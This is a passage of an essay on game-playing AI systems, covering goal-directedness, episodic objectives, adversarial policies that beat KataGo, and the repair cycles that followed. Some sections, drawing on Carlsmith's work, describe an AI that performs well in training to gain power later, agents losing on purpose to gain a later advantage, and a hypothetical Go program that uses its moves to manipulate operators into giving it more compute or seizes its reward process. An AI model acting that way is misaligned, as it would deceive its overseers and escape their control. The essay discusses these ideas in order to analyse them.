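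### Goals as predictions about new situations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sets a stricter test in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He thinks that if a system has a goal, knowing the goal should let us predict what the system will do in situations it has not encountered before.

Two programs can both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by reading the rules and working out the best move, and the other by looking up each position in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program adapts immediately, while the second keeps making lines of three, so only the first seems to be trying to win.

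A reader objected that somebody's goal must have gone into making the table. Shah agreed, but answered that this goal need not be inside the AI system or long-term.

AlphaGo Zero falls between the two programs. If its programmers reversed the winning condition, its search would score finished games by the new rule. But the search rarely reaches the end of the game from an opening position, so it relies on a network trained under the old rule. The program would probably play badly in the opening and better near the end. Without search, the network would keep playing normal Go.

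Shah notes that anyone who knows OpenAI Five learned through self-play can predict that it will cope badly with behaviour missing from its training, such as standing still to turn invisible. In such cases, knowing its training history leads to better predictions than assuming it will do whatever wins. Shah suspects that people sometimes attribute goals to a system because they don't yet understand how it works.

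Richard Ngo's more demanding criteria for agency include planning, awareness of oneself as part of the world, and sensitivity to long-term, large-scale outcomes. AlphaGo plans extensively but lacks the other two.

Ngo also suggests that goals usually come with a context. Someone who wants a coffee doesn't order ten to make it slightly more likely that one arrives. A system could likewise aim to win at Go only by playing Go, rather than by any available means. Omohundro's predictions would then not apply to it, even if it understood the world, but Ngo is unsure which kind of goal training will produce.

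### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function (a score for each outcome) than by guessing at random. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\hat\pi(D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

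The sum covers every decision $D$, each with $n_D$ options. Each $\hat\pi$ models something that pursues $U$ with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the skill level that best predicts the real system, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model therefore gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$. Random guessing gets $\log 0.5=-0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well.

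The score falls when a goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a target beside a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it went down, because more policies would have got there anyway. Similarly, if AlphaGo is so far ahead late in a Go game that nearly every move wins, its choice of a winning move is weak evidence that it is aiming to win.

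Shah's two noughts-and-crosses players would get the same score under the original rules, because the measure depends only on behaviour in a given environment. The researchers acknowledge this kind of weakness and suggest that looking inside a network might eventually reveal which goals would survive a change of conditions. Their method would also need a great deal of computation for anything as large as Go.

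The score also depends on the choice of target. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, since some utility function always fits them perfectly. Shah has used a similar point against the argument that any intelligent system must end up pursuing goals, because being describable as maximising something implies very little. Grace (2021) replied that the argument can matter without ruling out any behaviour, if it shows that goal-directed behaviour is more likely.

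The measure's most useful property for studying lasting aims is that a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect. If nothing carries over between matches, a program scores zero for the result of the next match, whatever its network contains. Against a person who remembers, it could score above zero. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if this match can affect the next one only through what the opponent remembers, a program aiming at the next result must appear at least as goal-directed towards what the opponent remembers as towards that result. In principle, researchers could therefore find signs of a lasting aim in a single match by checking whether the program seems to be managing the opponent's impressions.

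### This match and the next

Suppose a program will play two matches against the same person. In the first, it can make its usual strong move or an odd one that makes the person prepare for the wrong strategy. The odd move lowers its chance of winning the first match by 1 percentage point and raises its chance of winning the second by 10.

| Move | Chance of winning this match | Chance of winning the next | Expected wins |
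|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60% | 50% | 1.10 |
| Odd | 59% | 60% | 1.19 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning the current match chooses the usual move, because 60 is more than 59. One that maximises its total wins chooses the odd move. A program only has to give the next match more than a tenth of the weight of this one for the odd move to be better.

If the odd move did not lower the first program's chance of winning the current match, the program would have no reason to choose or avoid it and might play it by accident. An episodic objective, which counts only the current match, gives a program no reason to avoid influencing later ones.

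A bounded program would also choose the odd move if its developers treated both matches as one episode, just as one could treat a military campaign as a single game. It would still have nothing to pursue after the second match. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that episode length and training on long tasks affect how likely a system is to develop goals that extend beyond an episode.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, so it matters what counts as an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings in the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a game of chess. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pushes the system to care about consequences. If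 training penalises a program for ignoring the next game, the incentivised episode is longer than one game, even if the developers call each game an episode.

### AlphaGo Zero with unlimited computing power

Suppose someone ran AlphaGo Zero on an enormously powerful computer. Would it ever try to take over other computers so that it could play even better? Perhaps it could do so by choosing moves that somehow manipulated the people watching. (If its power were literally unlimited, it would gain nothing from more, so assume that more would still help a little.)

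It almost certainly would not. The reason could be its objective, its available actions or its model of the world. Changing these one at a time helps show which.

If AlphaGo Zero's objective were to win as many games as possible over all time, instead of only the current one, its behaviour would not change. Its search would still contain only Go positions, and every future game would still begin with an empty board, so the best plan would be to win each game as it came.

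Suppose a Go program could also send commands to its operating system. Its search relies on the rules of Go, which don't cover such commands, so it couldn't tell which ones were useful. Further training could change this, especially for a program like MuZero that learns its own model from experience. If some command gave the program more time to search and it then won more often, it could learn to use that command without understanding what a computer is.

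Finally, suppose that AlphaGo Zero had an accurate model of its computer and the people around it, but could only make legal Go moves and still aimed only to win the current game. Its search could evaluate whether a strange sequence of moves would persuade an operator to give it more time. This would be difficult, because one side's moves can carry only about 600 bits (about 75 moves with 250 options each), roughly the content of a 75-character message. But the search could still evaluate the plan, and nothing in the objective would rule it out. Carlsmith makes the related point that systems that optimize only for reward within the episode could still try to seize control of the process that assigns the reward.

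AlphaGo Zero is harmless mostly because its model of the world is limited, and its limited actions are a second barrier to harm. Its time-limited objective becomes important once both limits are gone.

This limits what we can learn from AlphaGo about systems for real conflict. An AI military planner needs information about people, computers and supply lines, and the ability to affect them. Its developers would have to rely on the objective and the time limit to keep its behaviour within bounds, and AlphaGo was not a test of whether those are enough by themselves.

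### When training rewards influence on later episodes

Developers can accidentally train a program to care about later episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
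|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each time the agent defects, it gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero to make training count only the current round, so an agent that behaved as intended would defect.

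Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, from the same family as the one OpenAI Five used, almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, large populations often learned to cooperate. Agents that had cooperated earlier collected better rewards later, so the system copied them, even though each agent's own training still ignored future rewards.

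Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes had the same effect without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last choice mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, even though defecting would earn more in any single round.

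In Carlsmith's StarCraft version of the selection problem, someone trains 1,000 agents for 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could improve its chances in the last game by sacrificing early ones, this selection would favour agents that did so.

Agents in AlphaStar's league could in principle influence which opponents they faced, because the league gave them more games against opponents they had trouble beating. An agent could lose to a weak opponent on purpose, to meet it more often and win later. But AlphaStar's training credited each action only with the result of its own match, so agents should not have learned to do this. Whether an agent learns such behavior can therefore depend as much on the training method as on the reward.

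Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of their simple tests, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced larger changes in users' interests.

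Researchers also select between systems when they keep the designs that work best. Carlsmith considers this a much weaker pressure than training itself.

### A policy need not pursue its reward

Even if training rewards nothing beyond the episode, the policy it produces could have a longer-term goal. Carlsmith imagines training a system to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, because pursuing that goal could produce equally good results in those ten minutes. As a rough parallel, evolution has never selected for concern about events a trillion years away, yet some people care about them.

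Soares makes the same point about what a system wants. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Then people invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted other things that used to go along with having children.

Rewarding an AI for apparent foresight can also give it long-term goals. In Carlsmith's example, a company rewards an AI today for decisions that seem likely to increase profits years from now. If people judge those decisions well enough, caring about long-term profit may be the AI's best way to earn the reward. A general staff would be doing much the same thing if it rewarded a planner for moves that seemed good for the whole war.

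The strongest evidence against AlphaGo Zero having a lasting goal is its design. The network's only inputs are the recent board positions and whose turn it is, so it can't distinguish the first game of a series from the last. Like OpenAI Five, it keeps no memory between games. Even if training had given either program a preference about future matches, the program would have had almost no information to act on.

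It is much harder to infer a system's goals from its play if it knows it is in training and expects to be used afterwards. If doing well keeps it in use, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to win, so we can't tell from its match results whether it has such a goal or cares only about the match.

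## What happens when opponents study the machine?

Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo and OG played two against OpenAI Five, so neither had much chance to learn where the program was weak. Opponents with more time and better access have found serious weaknesses, most clearly in Go. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly beaten KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, with a trick that a person can learn.

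### What a high win rate can hide

OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of its public online games in April 2019, yet a few teams beat it repeatedly. Both are possible because a win rate averages over all games, so it depends on how often the teams that can beat the program choose to play. Suppose a program plays 1,000 teams once each, and one team finds a trick that always works. The program still wins 99.9 per cent of its games. If that team comes back for another 100 games, the figure drops to about 91 per cent, though the program is no worse than before.

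We can learn even less about this from AlphaStar's mostly anonymous games on Battle.net, because a player who found something that worked could not seek out the program to try it again.

KataGo is open source, so an attacker can run a copy, play it millions of times, and check its network's output for any position.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network solely to beat KataGo. Their method resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, except that the opponent is a frozen copy of KataGo and the attacker learns only from its own moves. Unlike AlphaGo, the attacker also models its particular opponent, using KataGo's network during the search to predict KataGo's moves.

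An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the team first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did not search. As the network improved, they moved it to later versions and let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules for counting territory. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The team then added a rule to KataGo forbidding such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games.

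The researchers repeated the training against the version with the new rule, and the second attacker exposed a much deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

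This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one simulation in the search). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on expensive home hardware. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

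These results put a number on KataGo's exploitability. For a strategy $\pi$, it is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the share of games that $\pi$ wins against an opponent using $\sigma$, and $v$ is the share that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. If the players take turns with each colour and there are no draws, $v$ is 0.5. Go, like Stratego, is too large for anyone to calculate the minimum, but any particular opponent provides a lower bound. KataGo won 2.7 per cent of its games against the attacker, so its exploitability was at least 0.473, when the largest possible value is 0.5.

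The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. Researchers had expected such circles to become rare among strong players of games like Go.

### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

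Go players had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness before a machine found it. People could then exploit it themselves.

Self-play probably didn't expose the problem because both sides shared it. If neither player's network detects that a ring is in danger, neither player tries to capture one, so the games contain few examples to learn from. Search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine, so it has much of the same weakness. KataGo's training included nothing like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

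### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

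In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair, which KataGo's developers had since extended, and two other defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023 version) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
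| Practice from attack positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. More search reduces the problem considerably, because the sequence is only a few moves long.

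In each of the nine rounds, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. With 256 visits, each defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95 per cent of the time, and later defenders kept the skills they had learned in earlier rounds. But when Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that had not taken part in these rounds, it won 81 per cent of its games using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation. The defence still had some effect, since this attacker won only 4 per cent of games once the defender used 4,096 visits.

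The attackers' 42 per cent win rate is alarming because they play Go badly, and a program that far above human level should beat a bad player nearly every time. The win rate doesn't give a positive lower bound on exploitability, though, because an equilibrium player would also lose, on average, half its games to another equilibrium player.

People find the variations on the ring about equally easy to handle. A novice who has heard about the attack can learn to defend against it, whereas KataGo learned to defend against particular rings and then lost to one with a different shape.

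The third defence tested one explanation for this. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it analysed the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, and a ring can be too large to recognise that way. The team trained a Go program that instead used a transformer, the design behind modern language models, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached about the level of top professionals with enough search. The ring attack still worked. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

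Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the remaining cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is the only one. They trained two networks on a million human games, with no self-play, and tested them on 24 games from the original attack. The convolutional network was vulnerable, with an "attack probability" of 70 per cent. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer designs reduced this to 24 per cent. That is a real improvement against known attacks, but KataGo's developers had already shown that these are fairly easy to stop. Training a new attacker against the mixed network is a harder test.

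The KataGo project has since changed its design too. It released its first version with transformers in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. But its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all of those networks share. The 2024 experiment suggests that changing the design does not remove this particular weakness.

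### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo, starting each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits this important condition.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Lee Sedol had played AlphaGo on even terms.

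Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5, according to the Korean reporter 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. If his starting lead was worth about 17 points, KataGo recovered roughly 12 of them in the second game and 5 in the third. This suggests that Shin won by holding on to the lead he had been given. He would not necessarily have lost even games by those margins, since a player who is ahead will often give up points for safety.

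He changed his approach for the second game, choosing a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He then mostly avoided fights. 羊城晚报 adds a psychological reason for avoiding them: when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent assumes that it has already found the answer.

technews (2026), in *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*, a Japanese summary of a Korean report, has Shin's own explanation. He said that he had copied the AI style of play in the first game, which led to fierce fighting and defeat. By the third, he had also noticed that KataGo tended to mirror a certain corner opening, and he started from the other side to avoid this.

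Shin therefore carried lessons from one game to the next, as an enemy will do according to the objection from conflict. KataGo had no memory of the earlier games. But three games are too few to show how much his study helped, since he would have had a 50% chance of winning the match even if every game had been a coin toss.

The match suggests that KataGo is around two stones ahead of the best human at ordinary Go under these time limits. Shin needed to receive two stones, while Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine and still win. The versions and conditions differed, but Pelrine is obviously not eleven stones stronger than the best player in the world. He won because he knew a specific weakness in the bot's play.

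### Who does the adapting

KataGo did not adapt to the ring attack during play. Its developers collected positions, online players sent in new kinds of ring, and another training run produced a better network. Copies of the old network still lose to the same attack they lost to in 2022.

KataGo had no lasting goal, but giving it one would not have helped much. Even if its goal had been to win every game of Go for the next hundred years, its network would still have rated the ring as safe. KataGo needed a record of its defeats and a way of retraining on them, and a bounded procedure can supply both. For example, after each loss a program could find the position where the estimated chance of winning fell from 99 per cent to almost nothing and add it to the next training run. Libratus's overnight repairs were a procedure of this kind.

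There is good reason to look for a system's weaknesses before an opponent finds them, and the nine rounds of attack and repair show that a bounded process can do this. Each training run had a target and a rule for when to stop. A defender of agents could reply that a system with lasting aims would look for its own weaknesses. But the process failed because its attackers explored too few kinds of ring, and lasting aims would not have changed that.

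The attacking programs were limited too. Each learned to win a single game against a frozen opponent and kept no memory afterwards. The researchers supplied the lasting aim that connected a series of these programs over several years. They chose the target, noticed when a repair had worked, and decided to try again.

The same is true of KataGo's defenders. KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 and has used computers lent by more than 1,500 people. Each self-play game and each update to the network is a bounded task. The run has no planned end, but the people who maintain KataGo are the ones who want to keep improving it. In Drexler's terms, the repair is a service they use for that purpose. Richard Ngo's worry about oversight would apply if they gave a program the job of keeping KataGo unbeatable permanently, since that job would never end.

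Tseng and colleagues suggest another possibility, a defence that updates the program while attackers are still trying to learn an exploit. This would repair weaknesses sooner, but opponents could mislead the program as it learned by faking a habit, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Whether repair from outside is good enough depends on how long it takes and what happens in the meantime. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a defender who sees an attack can usually block that particular one with relatively little computation. But the attacker moves first, and every copy of the program has the same weakness until the repair arrives. KataGo's developers needed about five months to make the original attack fail reliably, at least at low levels of search. They could take that long because a lost game of Go does no harm and doesn't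 affect the next one. A military system fooled in a similar way might suffer losses on the first day that no later update could reverse.

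## How much human work went into each system?

KataGo's developers had to repair it after each new kind of attack, and people did a great deal of work on the other programs before those programs faced an opponent. If people supplied most of the knowledge for each game, the ability to beat adapting opponents belonged to the whole project and not just to the program that played. But people may soon be much less necessary if that knowledge came from a simple method and enough computing power.

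### The ledger

Author lists give a rough idea of team size. The 2016 AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, the OpenAI Five paper has 25, the AlphaStar paper has 42 and the Pluribus paper has two.

| System | Human games used | What people built or chose | Scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 160,000 | Inputs specific to Go | 30 million self-play games for the value network |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | The rules and symmetries of the board | 4.9 million self-play games in three days |
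| OpenAI Five | Only to vary which items heroes bought in training | Rewards, item purchases, the order of learning abilities | 180 days, on up to 1,536 graphics processors for updating the network |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 | Limits on speed and view, the league's structure | 44 days on 384 of Google's AI chips |
| Pluribus | None | A simplified game with fewer bet sizes and grouped hands | 8 days on one 64-core server |
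| Cicero | 125,261 | Labels linking messages to moves, filters for bad messages | A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, plus self-play |

Cicero's figure comes from USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* and includes the players' negotiations as well as their moves. Cicero's language model learned from the labels to write messages that fitted a chosen plan.

Pluribus was by far the cheapest. Computing its blueprint strategy cost about $144 at the cloud rates of the time, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. That took 12,400 core hours, whereas Carnegie Mellon University gives about 15 million for Libratus, which played against only one opponent at a time. The $144 excludes the researchers' time, what they had learned from building Libratus, and help from people like the poker champion Darren Elias. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Elias played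 against the bots during development and told the scientists when the bots made a mistake.

OpenAI's published figure is incomplete too. Berner and colleagues report that training OpenAI Five up to its match against OG took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. They counted only the processors that adjusted the network, which made up roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Most of the rest paid for playing the training games.

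For AlphaStar, we can see how much the human data mattered. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues rated agents that used it in different ways, on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
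| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points until the developers also used the human games to keep the agents close to human play, so the data was important throughout training.

### Operating on a network

Valve released three new versions of Dota 2 while OpenAI Five was training, and OpenAI's team kept adding to what the program could observe and do. Restarting training after every change would have taken too long, so the team used a process it called "surgery", altering the existing network so that it played as well as before and then continuing to train it.

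Suppose part of the network multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $W$ to get an output $y=Wx$. The team wants to add a new input, such as the time until certain creatures appear on the map. They give it a weight of zero:

$$y=\begin{bmatrix}W & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\x_{\text{new}}\end{bmatrix}=Wx$$

The new input's weight starts at zero, so the input doesn't affect the output and the program loses no skill. If the information is useful, further training moves the weight away from zero.

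Some changes were harder, such as doubling the network's memory from 2,048 units to 4,096. The team could not set all the new weights to zero, because the new units would have stayed identical to one another. They instead used small random weights, making them as large as they could without noticeably weakening the program.

In Dota 2, a player can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written script originally decided when OpenAI Five would do this. When the team let the network decide instead, the network bought revivals badly at first and began adapting its whole strategy to games in which every player did so badly. The team then gradually increased the share of training games in which the network had control, from none to all, and slowed down if the program's rating fell.

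Berner and colleagues report over twenty "surgeries" in ten months, each a change to the system that let them continue training without starting over. Only three of the 15 dates in their list of major changes are for new versions of Dota 2, so most of the surgeries served the developers' own improvements. They estimate that retraining from scratch after each change would have extended the project to 40 months.

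Surgery also left the program weaker than it could have been. After the match against OG, the team trained a new network, called Rerun, using the final design from the start. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games.

### One product per game

These projects fit Drexler's account of services well. People chose the game, decided what counted as success, looked at what went wrong and changed the design. Each project produced a player for one game, and sometimes for only part of it. For example, a few weeks before AlphaStar's test on Battle.net, the game's publisher replaced some of the maps. Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play only on the four maps that remained from the old set rather than retrain it.

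DeepMind described AlphaStar's league training as "fully automated", so the league could produce new opponents and expose weaknesses for 44 days without anyone choosing them. But its designers had already decided which kinds of opponent to include and when to add them.

Rerun fits this account less well. It suggests that people spent much of the ten months finding a good design, and that once they had one, training a new network took far less human work. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run, but people only have to learn such lessons once. If those lessons also apply to other games, each new system will need less human work than the last.

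### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument between the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could suddenly become more capable than the rest of the world combined, which they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected capable AI to need a lot of knowledge about particular fields and many specialised parts from different companies.

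Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. The program was also simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it without a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

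He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system, which allows self-play, while the real world may contain facts that take much longer to learn. He argued that Hanson's side should then state this as a new assumption and watch for evidence against it, since being wrong would be disastrous.

Hanson answered that software has long had simple, general tools. Programs sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people can, but neither tool brought general intelligence much closer. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more good tool, and as little evidence about whether a few tools will ever be enough to do everything people do.

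Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be right about Go. Yudkowsky argues that a simple method can replace expertise within a field, and Hanson argues that covering many fields at once takes more than a simple method. Two systems from 2019 gave Hanson some support even within single games. OpenAI Five relied on rewards and scripts that people had written, and AlphaStar was very weak without training on human games.

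Neither position settles whether capable systems need persistent goals. Yudkowsky's still matters for Drexler's model because that model relies on people to direct development, and people have less control over a process that needs little from them and moves faster than they can follow.

### One method for many games

AlphaZero's search does not work for poker, and the methods behind Pluribus were not designed for Go. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) later combined the two approaches. Its program builds a search tree by adding promising positions, as AlphaZero does, but alternates this with regret minimisation over the tree built so far. Its network receives the public situation and the probability of each thing a player might be hiding. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the same calculation covers them as a simple case.

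The team trained the program separately for four games:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Chess | Stronger than the program Stockfish 8 with one second per move on four processor threads |
| Go | Won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero |
| Two-player no-limit poker | Beat Slumbot, the best openly available program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand |
| Scotland Yard, in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive | Won 55 per cent of games against the best earlier program |

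Student of Games lost heavily to AlphaZero at Go, even though it ran twice as many search simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that regret minimisation is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden, and they describe this as a trade-off for generality. The method saved people from inventing a new algorithm for each game, but the researchers still had to reduce poker's 20,000 possible actions to four or five, and training took about as much computing power as AlphaZero's, which ran on 3,500 of Google's AI chips.

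Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars, and their paper on it has six authors. DeepMind's earlier attempt at Stratego involved dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computation. Sokota and colleagues attribute the saving to a method that learns more from each game and to a custom simulator that runs millions of moves a second.

They then applied the same techniques to other games, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Their Hanabi programs set new records for every number of players from two to five, and the two-player version used about a hundredth of the computation behind the previous record. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, their program beat the two leading bots. Hanabi rewards helping a partner and Stratego rewards deceiving an enemy,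 so success at both is stronger evidence for a general method than success at two similar board games would be.

These results favour Yudkowsky's view within a game. Most of the remaining human work is describing the game to a computer. Sokota and colleagues say their approach suits problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Stratego has a short rulebook, so they could build one. Hanson's doubts about complexity still apply to war. Nobody has a comparable simulator of a war, because it would have to predict what governments, soldiers and civilians do, and a program trained on a poor simulator would learn tactics that win in the simulator but may not work in a real war.

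### A language model builds the player

By 2026, language models could do some of the development work too. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Each model started with a bot that only gathered resources, along with the code of three demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a map analysis tool. It could compile its bot, play practice games and read records of what happened, but it had no internet access. The program in its folder when the hour ended was its entry.

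Each model built five bots. Every finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. The opponents were ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39 per cent.

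GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7 per cent of their games, or about 19 out of 270, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Those three are a modest standard compared with AlphaStar's opponents. Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten even a strong casual player. The one-hour limit held the models back, but they had the advantage of practising against the same 13 bots that would decide their scores. The benchmark doesn't test their bots against unfamiliar opponents.

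The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started practising against these opponents early in the hour, while their bots were still losing. This is only a correlation across nine models, and Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. AlphaStar's designers had to build a preference for difficult opponents into their league, but these language models chose difficult opponents themselves.

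This division of labour is close to the one Drexler proposed, in which building new services is itself a service. A general agent spends an hour developing a bot that only plays StarCraft, so both the development and the play are bounded tasks. People still provided the game, the tools, the opponents and the definition of success, but they did not diagnose the bot's defeats or decide what to change next. OpenAI's team had done that work themselves for ten months.

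Faster development could also mean a quicker fix when an opponent finds a weakness. KataGo's developers took months to make such a fix, while a language model can rewrite a StarCraft bot many times in an afternoon. So far, the bots rewritten this way are much weaker players than the systems that took longer to develop.

A language model that writes bots also needs different safeguards than the bots do, because it knows about computers and people and can edit files and run programs. In StarSkirmish, the model was limited by a one-hour time limit, a lack of internet access and the task it was assigned.

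## Does a human partner still add anything to a chess engine?

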